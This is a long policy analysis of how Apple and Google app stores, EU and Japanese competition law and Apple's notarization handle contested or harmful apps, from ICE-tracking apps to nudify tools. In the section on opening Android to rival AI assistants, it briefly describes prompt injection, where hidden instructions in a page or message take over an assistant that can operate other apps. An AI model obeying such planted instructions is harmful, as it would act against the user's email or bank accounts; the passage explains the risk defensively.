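DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 when its free chatbot app rose quickly up the download charts. European data protection authorities objected that DeepSeek sent users' personal data to China, because they doubted that Chinese law protected the data as well as EU law does.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy, and on 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Developers can withdraw their own apps from a country, so the disappearance doesn't prove that Apple or Google removed the app.

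Germany offers a clearer test because the authority there went directly to the stores. In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA, which requires platforms to decide promptly how to act on such reports. Google said it had received the notice and was reviewing it. Apple made no public comment at the time. Neither company announced a removal that summer, and the app apparently stayed in their German stores.

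Kraakman thought gatekeepers were useful in situations much like this one. A Berlin official has little power over a company in Hangzhou with no branch in the EU, but Apple and Google have offices, revenue and legal duties in Europe. Even so, the request seems to have had no visible effect.

The stores had some excuse. Kamp's notice was a report of illegal content, which left the decision to them. To agree with it, Apple and Google would have had to judge whether Chinese law protects personal data well enough. That is a question for a court or regulator, and app reviewers can't answer it by trying the app. An order from an authority with power over the stores would have been harder to leave unanswered. Removing the app also wouldn't have fully cut off access, since Germans could still have opened DeepSeek's website, and the company publishes its models for others to run.

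### Governments against lawful apps

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and warned other users within five miles. In September 2025 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. On 2 October Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps after the Justice Department contacted the company. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) calls this a rare case of apps being removed because of a US federal demand. Google removed similar apps the same day for breaking its policies, and said the Justice Department had not approached it beforehand.

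Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (2025). There was a real risk, since someone had just shot at an ICE office, but it is much less clear whether the app contributed. In December, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told Apple that the gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the shooting. But Fortune (2025) had reported in October that officials said only that he had searched for apps of this kind, not whether he had used one. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, said that nobody needs an app to work out that there are ICE agents at an ICE facility. He also compared ICEBlock to navigation apps, including Apple's own Maps, that let drivers report speed traps.

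Apple has some precedent on its side. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, points out that Apple already banned apps for sharing the locations of drink-driving checkpoints, although as far as he knows neither those apps nor apps like ICEBlock are illegal. He also compares the case to HKmap Live, an app for tracking police during the Hong Kong protests, which Apple removed in 2019. Apple was at least consistent in removing police-tracking apps in both places, but both decisions sided with the police.

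The removal hurt ICEBlock more than it would have hurt most services. Tsai notes that it had no website or Android version, so people who already had the app could keep it but would get no updates and couldn't move it to a new phone. Apple's decision would therefore eventually kill the service. When Apple removed HKmap Live, that service could continue through its website, which users could add to their home screens.

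Apple's removal of Eyes Up is harder to defend on safety grounds. The app let people save and watch videos of ICE operations, and an attacker would learn much less about where agents are now from an archive of past videos than from a live map. According to FIRE's *Rosado et al v. Bondi et al*, Apple closely examined and approved the app, then removed it a month later under a rule against "mean-spirited" content. This is one side's account, because FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), a free-speech group, represents the app's creator, Mark Hodges. The rule against mean-spirited content is about as open to interpretation as the ban on upsetting content that Apple applied to Grok. Rules like these let a store act on a new kind of harm before anyone has written a specific rule, but a store can use them just as easily to satisfy an official.

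In February 2026 Hodges and the organiser of a Chicago Facebook group sued the attorney general and the homeland security secretary rather than Apple or Facebook. They argued that officials had forced the companies to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs were likely to win because officials had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution if the companies refused, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that Alonso called the officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats". FIRE's *VICTORY* reports that the government agreed to a permanent order against such pressure on 12 November 2026.

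The order binds officials, not Apple, which can still refuse to list Eyes Up for its own reasons. American law generally lets officials try to persuade a company but not coerce it, and a nervous company may comply before anyone makes a threat that a court would recognise. Google's statement that nobody had approached it is consistent with this kind of early compliance, but also with Google enforcing its own rules after a shooting.

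The House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Apple because it thought the company might still be hosting dangerous tracking apps, while Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, began asking why Apple had removed such apps. In a June 2026 letter, Raskin (2026) described ICEBlock's developers and others like them as people helping their communities look out for one another. Apple replied in July that it had acted over concerns about agents' safety after the Dallas shooting, including concerns the administration had raised (Sellers 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety*). Raskin challenged that explanation in September (Mendes 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*).

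### What the leverage depended on

The size of the developer seems to have mattered a good deal. Apple gave xAI several chances to fix Grok, but removed ICEBlock within days of the attorney general's public demand. Part of the difference has a more innocent explanation, which is that Apple could ask xAI to stop one of the many things Grok does. Reporting the location of agents was ICEBlock's whole purpose, so there was little to negotiate. That explanation is weaker for Eyes Up, a video archive, because its developer could moderate the videos. Apple also gave the makers of several nudify apps a chance to tighten their filters, so it wasn't patient only with Musk.

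By Apple's own account, publicity got its attention in the Grok case. Apple then handled everything in private, which may have made it easier for xAI to back down without appearing to lose. But the secrecy meant that other developers learned nothing about where the limit was, and the public couldn't judge whether Apple had settled for too little. It also makes the stores' record hard to assess. The Grok warning is public only because someone gave a letter to a journalist, and other large developers may have changed a product after a private call from Apple.

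Political pressure worked best when it came from people who could hurt the company. The Justice Department, which could threaten prosecution, got the removals it wanted without a court order. Three senators from the minority party, who could embarrass Apple, got a partial fix. The Berlin commissioner, who had a formal legal procedure but no deadline to enforce, got a promise to review the notice. Four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these, how fast the stores acted had little to do with how severe the harm was. An app that made sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere, stayed in the store, while an app for sharing lawful observations was removed.

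The effect of removing an app depended on whether users could reach the service another way. If Apple had removed Grok, iPhone owners could still have used it through a browser. Grok would have been less convenient to use, and xAI would have lost new customers and some subscription income. That serious commercial threat is probably why xAI kept submitting new versions. ICEBlock existed only as an iPhone app, so removal nearly ended it. A single gatekeeper therefore has the most power over small developers who depend on it completely, whether they make tools for creating fake nudes of classmates or maps of immigration raids. Letting people install apps from elsewhere would weaken Apple's hold over both.

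## What do the EU and Japanese laws force open, and what safety checks do they still allow?

EU and Japanese law now require Apple to let iPhone owners install rival app stores. Both laws still allow Apple and Google to check apps that come from elsewhere, but only for certain reasons. In the EU, those reasons are mainly about protecting the phone and its owner, so they don't apply well to nudify apps, which harm people other than the phone's owner.

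### What the DMA forces open

Three duties in the European Union's DMA matter most here.

Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to "allow and technically enable" the installation and "effective use" of other companies' apps and app stores, and to let people get them without going through the gatekeeper's own store. Android largely worked this way already, so the duty changed much more for Apple.

Article 6(7) covers interoperability, which here means letting other companies' products use the phone's functions. If a gatekeeper's own services can use a feature of the phone, the gatekeeper must give rivals effective access to that feature free of charge. For example, a rival AI assistant can claim the same access to an Android phone's microphone as Google's Gemini.

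Article 5(4) covers steering, which means telling users inside an app that they can buy elsewhere. It lets developers promote their offers to customers and conclude contracts with them "free of charge". This affects how people pay for apps more than which apps exist, and it contains no exception for safety.

### How far a gatekeeper may go to protect the phone

Article 6(4) has two exceptions. A gatekeeper may act to stop outside apps and stores from endangering the integrity of the hardware or operating system. It may also offer measures and settings "other than default settings" that help users protect their own security. Roughly, the second exception lets it offer optional protections but not turn them on by default.

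Under both exceptions, the measure must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify it. A gatekeeper that wants to scan every app for code that tampers with the operating system has a good argument, since it is hard to see a less restrictive way to catch such code. The argument for admitting only developers with a popular app and a long membership record is much weaker, because a new developer's app can be safe.

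An app that rewrites part of the operating system attacks its integrity, but an app can also harm the user's security without changing the system, for example by showing a fake bank login and collecting the password.

The difference matters more under Article 6(7), whose exception mentions only integrity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, the Commission interpreted that exception in an earlier decision about opening iOS to other companies' products, and found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cyber security and data protection as justifications. The Commission also held that Apple couldn't restrict other companies merely because they weren't Apple, since nobody outside Apple can verify whom Apple trusts.

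Users still have legal protection. Article 8 requires a gatekeeper to comply with the DMA while respecting EU privacy law and the rules on cybersecurity, consumer protection and product safety. Those laws also bind the outside developers directly. But the gatekeeper can't simply decide to enforce those laws itself by keeping rivals off the phone.

### Does harmful content count?

As worded, the two exceptions in Article 6(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act probably don't cover nudify apps. A nudify app doesn't have to damage the phone or threaten its owner's security, and neither exception mentions people who aren't using the phone.

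Apple could also seek an exemption under Article 10, which covers public health and public security. But the Commission decides whether to grant one, and sexual images of private individuals would be an unusual case of public security. Apple could also point to the consumer protection and product safety laws in Article 8. Those might help against an app that defrauds its buyers, but they are hard to apply to an app whose buyers are satisfied.

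National law is a more promising route. Article 1 bars member states from adding duties on gatekeepers to make markets fairer, but it lets them legislate on other matters as long as the duties don't depend on a company's gatekeeper status. A country could presumably require any company that approves apps, large or small, to refuse tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Apple would then be obeying a general law instead of choosing which rivals' apps to allow.

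Under the DMA, Apple and Google can still review apps and ban nudify apps in their own stores. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to an official store, and a ban that applies to every developer should easily meet that standard. But Apple can no longer keep an app off the iPhone entirely just by refusing it in the App Store.

### Japan's longer list of reasons

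Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act became law in June 2024 and has applied in full since 18 December 2025. PocketGamer.biz's *Japan cracks open the App Store and Google Play* reports that Apple and Google must now allow rival app stores, outside payment systems and links to outside purchases.

The Japanese act requires less opening than the DMA and allows more reasons for restriction. Companies need not allow downloads directly from websites, according to an official outline on Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation service, so anyone offering iPhone apps outside the App Store in Japan needs another store to carry them. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, sets out a closed list of acceptable justifications for restrictions in its guidelines, according to PPC Land's *Google and Apple face Japan's toughest mobile platform rules yet*.

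| | DMA | Japan's act |
|---|---|---|
| Rival app stores | Gatekeepers must allow them | Apple and Google must allow them |
| Apps straight from a website | Gatekeepers must allow them | No duty to allow them |
| Accepted reasons for restricting apps or stores | Integrity of the hardware and operating system; users' security, through optional settings | Cybersecurity, protection of users' information, protection of minors, physical safety of the phone, crime prevention |
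| Test | Strictly necessary, proportionate and justified by the gatekeeper | Necessary, with no less restrictive way to reach the same goal |

Two of the Japanese reasons could cover harmful AI apps. Protecting minors would support keeping a nudify app away from children, though an age limit might count as a less restrictive way to do that than a ban. Preventing crime would support blocking an app outright where making or sharing the images is a crime. Slaughter and May's *Japan starts public consultation on draft rules for smartphone software competition*, a law firm's note, says the draft rules generally let a company review individual apps for cybersecurity or "public order and morals", as long as it doesn't discriminate without good reason. A ban on nudify apps fits the last phrase. A ban on something a government merely dislikes could fit it too, and Apple's removal of the ICE apps shows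 how quickly such a ban can happen.

The Japanese regulator is stricter about warnings. Its guidelines rule out systematic warnings that rival stores are unsafe, because the regulator reasons that a company can get the same protection by reviewing the software. Apple may check a rival store, but it can't tell every customer that the store is dangerous.

Japan's enforcement also relies more on dialogue. According to *Competition Policy for Smartphones*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, Apple and Google file compliance reports, and the regulator compares these with what app developers tell it, then presses the companies for improvements in continuing talks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japanese regulator balances cybersecurity, competition concerns in MSCA implementation guidelines* praises the regulator's guidelines for balancing competition and security. ACT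 | The App Association, which speaks for small app developers, objects that the final guidelines fail to address its members' main concerns. Its independence is open to question, since Apple supplied more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*.

Apple also agreed to allow rival stores on iPhones in a December 2025 settlement with Brazil's competition authority. In the United States, the pressure to open app stores has come from Epic's lawsuits rather than a statute.

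### The Commission's cases against Apple

On 24 June 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over Apple's terms for developers. The proceedings covered Articles 6(4), 6(7), 5(4) and 5(7) (on payment systems) of the Digital Markets Act, according to *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million after finding that it had broken Article 5(4) by hindering developers from steering customers to offers elsewhere. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and this one was roughly 0.15% of Apple's annual sales.

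The same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings on installing apps from outside the App Store. heise online's *Apple torpedoes sideloading* sets out three complaints:

- **Installation.** Users had to get through ten or more steps, including changes to settings and warnings to confirm. The Commission called the process "excessively time-consuming and confusing".
- **Fees.** Developers had to accept new terms with a Core Technology Fee, which Apple charged according to the number of downloads.
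- **Eligibility.** A developer who wanted to offer apps from its own website needed an extremely popular app already in the App Store, more than two years in Apple's paid developer programme and a spotless reputation, which Apple itself would judge.

The Commission's preliminary view was that these conditions were neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. At that point the iPhone had only a few rival stores in the EU, including the Epic Games Store, AltStore PAL and Setapp, and nobody seemed to be offering apps directly from a website. Apple replied that the decisions were "bad for the privacy and security of our users". In September, Apple (2025) argued that the DMA exposed Europeans to more risk by forcing the company to allow stores and payment systems that might not meet the App Store's standards.

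The fine led Apple to change its charges but not drop them. By December 2025 it was taking 5% to 15% of customers' purchases outside the app, according to The Star's *App developers urge EU action on Apple fee practices* (2025). The Coalition for App Fairness, a group of developers and publishers, argued that the new fees still broke the law and asked the Commission to act.

Apple was meanwhile contesting its status as a gatekeeper. The duties apply only to services that the Commission has formally listed, so a win would have freed iOS and Apple's app stores from them. Apple lost its challenge to those listings on 8 July 2026 (Foo, *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech*, Reuters). The court also dismissed separate claims about iMessage, Apple's messaging service, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026).

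### Apple's terms of 18 August 2026

Six weeks later, Apple announced a single set of terms for every developer with apps in the EU, to take effect on 1 October. Apple (2026) said it had worked closely with the Commission and that the changes resolved their disagreements.

| How the customer gets the app and pays | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, paying through Apple | 26% | 15% |
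| App Store, another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, following a link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| Alternative marketplace or developer's website | 5% | none |

Apple says most developers qualify for the reduced rates. On a €10 purchase outside the App Store, Apple collects 50 cents. This Core Technology Commission replaces the old fee of €0.50 for each user's first install in a year, which applied only to very large developers. For them, the new charge is lower whenever the average user spends less than €10 a year, and a very popular free app now owes nothing. A small paid app outside the App Store may be worse off, because it was too small to owe the old fee.

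Apple also relaxed the rules on who may run an alternative marketplace or offer apps from a website. A company can qualify with a moderate financial-stability score from the ratings firm Dun & Bradstreet, a stock market listing, venture funding from an established investor, or an audit by a licensed accountant. Government bodies, schools and non-profits also qualify. The old rules had excluded nearly everyone, including many honest developers. Under the new rules, Apple checks whether an organisation is real and solvent, so a well-funded nudify business could qualify.

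Apple kept notarization for every app from outside the App Store. It said that when an app comes straight from a website, no marketplace operator supervises it, so a bad actor could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed.

The terms also protect children. App Store apps for users under 13 can't link to websites for purchases, and apps for users under 18 must involve a parent before an outside payment. Apple says it worked with the Commission on these measures. They restrict steering, and Article 5(4) has no exception for child safety, so the Commission seems willing to accept some protections that the article doesn't mention. But these measures address scams and spending, not what an app produces.

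### The objections, and what is still open

A Commission spokesperson endorsed the changes in the press, but many developers were dismayed. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, collects reactions, including Epic's description of the charges as "junk fees" and the Apple commentator John Gruber's verdict that this was "a near-total victory for Apple". However, according to a report Tsai quotes, Apple had warned in a regulatory filing that it might not be allowed to charge any commission on outside purchases.

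On 8 September, the Coalition for App Fairness and 17 other organisations sent the Commission a letter, *Open letter Apples new EU business terms* (2026). Their strongest point was about steering. The Commission's April 2025 decision required steering to be free, and Apple was now charging 15%. The decision allowed a fee for bringing a developer a new customer, if the fee matched the value of that introduction. Apple might defend the 15% on that basis, especially since the new terms put a seven-day limit on it. But Apple had just abolished its "initial acquisition fee", and someone who has used an app for years is hardly a new customer when they follow a link.

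The signatories' objection to the 5% fee rests more on a prediction that it will keep rival stores too small to compete with Apple. They note that Windows and Linux developers can distribute their own software without paying a platform fee. That comparison shows that an operating system can survive without such a charge, but not how many rival stores would fail because of this one. Nobody could know that yet, because the terms had not taken effect.

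Financial interests also influence the coalition's view. Its founders include Epic, Spotify and Match Group, according to the Coalition for App Fairness' *Time for the European Commission to Blow the Final Whistle on Apple* (2025), and firms like these would keep more of their revenue if Apple's fees fell. But ARTICLE 19 and the consumer organisation Euroconsumers, which also signed, would not save any money on commissions.

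In the letter's most important passage for safety, the signatories object that Apple still requires developers outside the App Store to register, submit apps for review and sign its contracts. Apple would use these same controls to block a dangerous app. However, the Commission could change fees and checks separately, for example by cutting Apple's fees to zero while leaving every check in place.

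The Commission issued a formal decision and a fine in the steering case in April 2025, but it has published no decision finding that the August terms cure the breach. The installation case under Article 6(4) reached preliminary findings and appears to have been settled in practice without being formally closed. *Keeping the Gate* described it as ongoing in July 2026, and in September the signatories could find no formal decision that closed it. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a critical commentary on the August deal, says the same and urges the Commission not to drop the case.

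The lack of a reasoned decision hurts both sides of the safety argument. To issue one, the Commission would probably have had to say which of Apple's checks on outside apps are strictly necessary. Developers could then have challenged its answer in court, and Apple would have known how much checking it could defend. Notarization now continues with the Commission's apparent consent but without a public ruling on how far it may go.

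### Opening Android to rival AI assistants

For Google, the Commission did issue a decision under Article 6(7). In January 2026 it opened a "specification" proceeding, which sets out what a company has to do to comply with a duty, and it adopted the final measures on 16 July. The decision is binding, but it isn't a finding that Google broke the law and can't include a fine.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains the reasoning. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, and on those phones Gemini can do things that rival assistants can't. Google must open 11 features, which fall into four groups:

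- starting the assistant, for example with a spoken wake word or a long press on the home button
- understanding what the user is doing, through the screen, the sensors and data that other apps have stored on the phone
- acting for the user, by sending a message, changing a setting or operating another app's screen in the background
- using the phone's resources, including the AI models that run on it

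A rival assistant could then, for example, open a food delivery app, find the user's usual order and fill in the address. Google must provide this access for free on every manufacturer's Android phones, and can't reserve it for the user's default assistant. Most of the measures must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

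Google may require assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before they can use five of the 11 features: operating other apps' screens, carrying out tasks inside apps, changing system settings, reading data that apps store on the phone, and making suggestions from the user's context. Google and independent certifiers will decide within four weeks of an application whether an assistant qualifies.

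*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe (2026)*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the April draft of these measures well targeted because it covered the points of access an assistant needs to work properly on an Android phone. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the final decision and accused Google of presenting a competition problem as a privacy and security one.

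### The security objections

Google made its fullest case in August, in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). Kleidermacher and Liderman, both heads of Android security at Google, worry about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over an assistant that reads it. An ordinary app that is tricked can do limited damage because Android keeps apps separate, but an assistant that can operate other apps could spread the damage to the user's email or bank account.

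They make three specific complaints, and the evidence for each is different.

They say that any app will be able to request continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. The Commission's list supports this, since access to live sensor data isn't among the five restricted features. The Commission answers that rivals will face the same conditions on user consent and awareness as Google does. That is fair to rivals but does less to protect a visitor whose conversation the phone picks up without their consent.

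They also say that users must have a way to bypass certification and give any app the restricted powers, a bypass that scammers would talk their victims into using. The Commission's public explanation stresses that users decide which assistants to trust, but doesn't discuss this bypass. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three complaints, because certification protects people least if a caller can persuade them to bypass it.

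Their third complaint is that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google. This looks overstated. According to *Keeping the Gate*, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. *Keeping the Gate* instead criticises the Commission for giving Google too much discretion over its competitors. Standards such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard for an outsider to test, so Google could apply them more harshly to a strong rival than to a weak one.

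Twelve outside specialists, whom Google calls independent, signed its post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB, which could win business from a stricter certification scheme. Another works for NCC Group, which supports an app-security alliance that Google steers with Meta and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Migrates Under JDF*. One is at Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm. These ties are a reason to check the specialists' claims, but people who test security for a living are also the most likely to spot a real flaw.

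Trusted Future's *Trust Endangered* (2026) attacked the plan in stronger language, warning that AI agents would "run rampant on your phone". Trusted Future describes itself as a non-profit, and its mission statement names no funder. Its report criticized the April draft, before the final decision, so it doesn't account for the five restricted features that the Commission added in July.

The Commission replied that the measures contain "robust safeguards" (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It pointed to certification, user consent, and the privacy and cybersecurity laws that apply to every assistant, whoever makes it. It also reminded Google that the company remains responsible for protecting Android's integrity.

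The certification scheme lets Google judge how an AI service behaves, which is better suited to catching harmful AI apps than scanning their code. But the power to suspend an assistant depends on harm to its users, so an assistant that makes fake nude images of strangers on request might still qualify for certification. Google has to publish draft criteria by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May.

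## What does Apple's notarization check, and could it stop a harmful AI app?

Apple still checks every app that reaches an iPhone from outside the App Store. This check, called notarization, covers malware, deception and misuse of the phone owner's data, but mostly not what an app shows or produces. A nudify app that openly advertises its purpose is therefore more likely to pass than one that hides it.

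### From submission to revocation

Apple described the procedure in *Complying with the Digital Markets Act* (2024), published shortly before the first rival stores opened. Whichever route developers choose, they must first join Apple's developer programme and sign a licence agreement promising to obey the law and not to design or market apps for harassing or abusing people.

The app then goes through these steps:

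1. The developer uploads the finished app and chooses a type of review. According to Apple's *Submit for Notarization*, an app judged only on the notarization rules can go to alternative marketplaces and, in the EU, websites. An app that passes the full App Review can go to the App Store as well.
2. Apple's software scans the app for known malware and other threats, drawing on data from earlier cases.
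3. A human reviewer runs the app on an isolated system, to see whether it works as described and whether it poses as another app or tricks people into handing over data.
4. Apple signs the app. It also encrypts it, according to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024).
5. When someone installs the app, the phone checks that nobody has altered it since Apple signed it and that the installation began from an authorised source.
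6. Apple repeats its checks for each new version.

Apple can also act after people have installed an app. It can stop known malware from opening, and it can withdraw an app's notarization to prevent new installs. But it has to learn about the problem first. Apple wrote that it finds new threats in the App Store partly through user reviews and customer feedback, and that it would not have these signals for apps from elsewhere. It therefore made continuous monitoring a condition of running an alternative marketplace.

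Apple first used the name on the Mac, where notarization is much less thorough. A Mac developer uploads a program, and Apple's software scans it for malicious code and signing errors, usually within minutes. Nobody at Apple tries the program, and a determined Mac owner can still open one that Apple never notarized. On the iPhone, a person checks the app against part of the App Store's rulebook, as Tsai points out, and an ordinary owner has no setting that overrides a refusal.

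### Which rules apply outside the App Store

Apple uses one rulebook, the *App Review Guidelines*, for both kinds of review and labels each rule that also applies to notarized apps. The table follows the version of 6 February 2026, except for the last row, which covers a change Apple made on 16 October.

| Subject | Apple's rule | Binds every notarized app | Binds App Store apps |
|---|---|---|---|
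| Malware | No code that may harm the operating system or hardware (2.5.3) | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | No hidden features (2.3.1(a)), no impersonating other apps (4.1(b)) | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Consent before collecting or sharing personal data (5.1) | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | No overtly sexual or pornographic material (1.1.4) | No | Yes |
| User-generated content | Filters, a way to report content, and blocking of abusive users (1.2) | No | Yes |
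| AI-generated intimate images | Developers must prevent and remove them if the person did not consent (1.2, revised) | Apparently not | Yes |

The rules Apple still applies to apps distributed outside the App Store mostly protect the phone and its owner, much like the exceptions in the DMA. Apple lists the same rules for Japan, although Japanese law would allow restrictions for more reasons.

An app openly sold for undressing people in photographs could contain no malware, ask its user for access to the photo library and do what its description promises. A reviewer would struggle to find a marked rule that it breaks. The best candidate is the privacy rule, because Apple forbids developers to transmit "someone's personal data" without that person's permission. Read literally, this protects the person in the picture. But it would also stop an ordinary photo editor from uploading a picture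 of a birthday party until every guest had agreed, so Apple is unlikely to read it that way.

Apple has a better argument under the licence agreement. An app advertised for undressing classmates is fairly clearly marketed for abuse, and Apple can close the account of a developer who breaks the agreement, which shuts down every route that needs Apple's signature. Apple might then have to justify the closure under the DMA, and it's not clear Apple would succeed.

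Apple has somewhat more power over chatbots, because the marked rules include one against apps that risk physical harm. A companion chatbot that urged its user to stop eating could fail notarization under that rule, if the reviewer triggered the behaviour in a short test. Developers of notarized apps that host other people's chatbots must also keep underage users away from any that exceed the app's age rating. But the requirement to filter objectionable material in those chatbots applies only in the App Store.

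### Hot Tub

In its 2024 paper, Apple warned that it could not keep apps that distribute pornography off alternative marketplaces. Eleven months later, in February 2025, the marketplace AltStore PAL released Hot Tub, a browser for adult videos, to iPhone owners in the EU. Apple had notarized the app, and AltStore advertised it as the first porn app that Apple had approved.

Apple told journalists that hardcore porn apps put EU users at risk, especially children, and would undermine trust in the iPhone. It denied approving of Hot Tub, which it said it would never offer in its own store, and blamed the European Commission for requiring it to let marketplaces distribute such apps. It also said that Epic and AltStore might not share its concern for safety. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, replied that Epic's store did not carry Hot Tub and had never carried a porn app. Epic had, however,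 supported AltStore with a grant.

AltStore's cheeky slogan had some basis, because Apple's staff had examined the app and Apple had signed it. The review was mostly a technical check rather than a judgment of the app's content, so Apple was right that approval implied no endorsement. But iPhone owners could hardly be expected to know the difference.

The complaint about children deserves more weight than the one about trust. But Hot Tub changed less than Apple implied, because the same phones could already open pornographic websites in Safari. Apple also lets App Store apps show incidental adult material from a web-based service if the user has switched it on through the service's website. For parents, the practical protection is the age rating, and Apple requires developers of notarized apps to answer its rating questions honestly. That protection can fail badly even inside the App Store,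 where the face-swap app was rated for four-year-olds.

Hot Tub is only a partial precedent for nudify apps, because it showed videos to adults who wanted to watch them, while a nudify app harms people who did not consent. A government or court might consider that difference enormous, but notarization has no content rule that separates the two, so a reviewer applying the rules marked for notarization has to ask the same questions about both.

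### What changed in October 2026

Apple has extended one ban on harmful apps to alternative distribution. Until October 2026, the legal section of the guidelines warned that Apple would notify the authorities about apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the 16 October revision, Apple removes such apps from the App Store and also blocks them from alternative distribution. Exploitation here includes child sexual abuse material, according to *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), from the Japanese site すまほん!!.

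The new rule on AI-made intimate images very probably applies only in the App Store. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Apple announced removal from the App Store as the penalty for failing to prevent such images. The announcement mentioned alternative distribution only for trafficking and child exploitation. Apple also put the rule in guideline 1.2, which did not apply to notarized apps in the February version.

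Even within the App Store, the rule looks weaker in the guideline than in Apple's announcement. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate images. Rijo compared the announcement with the guideline, which lists such images among the problems that user content can cause, next to copyright infringement and anonymous bullying, and then repeats the four safeguards Apple already required. Apple had added the enforcement steps in June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Apple asks the developer to remove the content and submit an improvement plan, and may take the app down until it improves. Serious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal.

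The ban on child exploitation may matter more for nudify apps outside the App Store. A tool that can make a fake nude from any photograph can also make one of a 15-year-old, which many countries treat as child sexual abuse material. Apple could argue that a nudify app with no reliable way to reject pictures of minors facilitates exploitation, and block it everywhere. Apple has not announced that it will apply the rule this way. General image editors with weak filters have the same flaw, so Apple would also have to decide how weak a filter must be to justify blocking an app.

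Apple went beyond protecting phones and their owners when it extended this ban. The ban has little to do with the integrity of the operating system, but I can hardly imagine the Commission defending a trafficking app's right to be installed. Extending a ban on tools built to undress people in images without their consent might be nearly as safe for Apple. I can't see an obvious reason why Apple left it out, unless it feared an argument over how to distinguish such tools from photo editors.

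Apple's rules on hidden features also apply to apps distributed outside the App Store. Since March 2024, Apple has been able to block apps from alternative distribution for breaking these rules, according to iClarified's *Apple Announces Updates to App Review Guidelines* (2024). The October revision added guideline 2.5.19, which also covers developers who disguise their code to conceal a function. すまほん!! lists the penalties as removal from the App Store and loss of the developer account. Losing the account would also end notarization, so the guideline affects apps distributed elsewhere even if Apple did not write it for them.

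### Refusals, revocations and the question of control

Apple's most disputed decisions on notarization have had little to do with dangerous content. In June 2024 it refused to notarize UTM SE, an app for running old computer operating systems on an iPhone. Apple cited its rule against apps that download and run code, and said that an exception for game emulators applied only in the App Store and did not cover UTM SE anyway. In July it reversed the decision and allowed the app. The rule has a security purpose, because an app that can load new code after review can do things the reviewers never checked. But the quick reversal suggests that UTM SE posed little threat.

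In July 2024, Epic said that Apple had twice refused to notarize the Epic Games Store because its "Install" button and its label for in-app purchases looked too much like Apple's. Apple then accepted the store and asked Epic to change the design later. Apple's February 2026 guidelines still forbid notarized apps from being confusingly similar to the App Store. The rule could stop a fake App Store that steals passwords, but Apple can also use it to delay a competitor, since any app store needs a button that installs apps.

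In the third case, Apple revoked an app's notarization. In the summer of 2025 it withdrew notarization from iTorrent, a file-sharing app that people installed through AltStore PAL. The developer, Daniil Vinogradov, complained that there had been no warning. Apple later said it had acted to comply with government sanctions rules. The case shows that Apple can stop the distribution of a notarized app for legal reasons unrelated to malware. If a country outlawed nudify apps, Apple could enforce the ban outside its own store.

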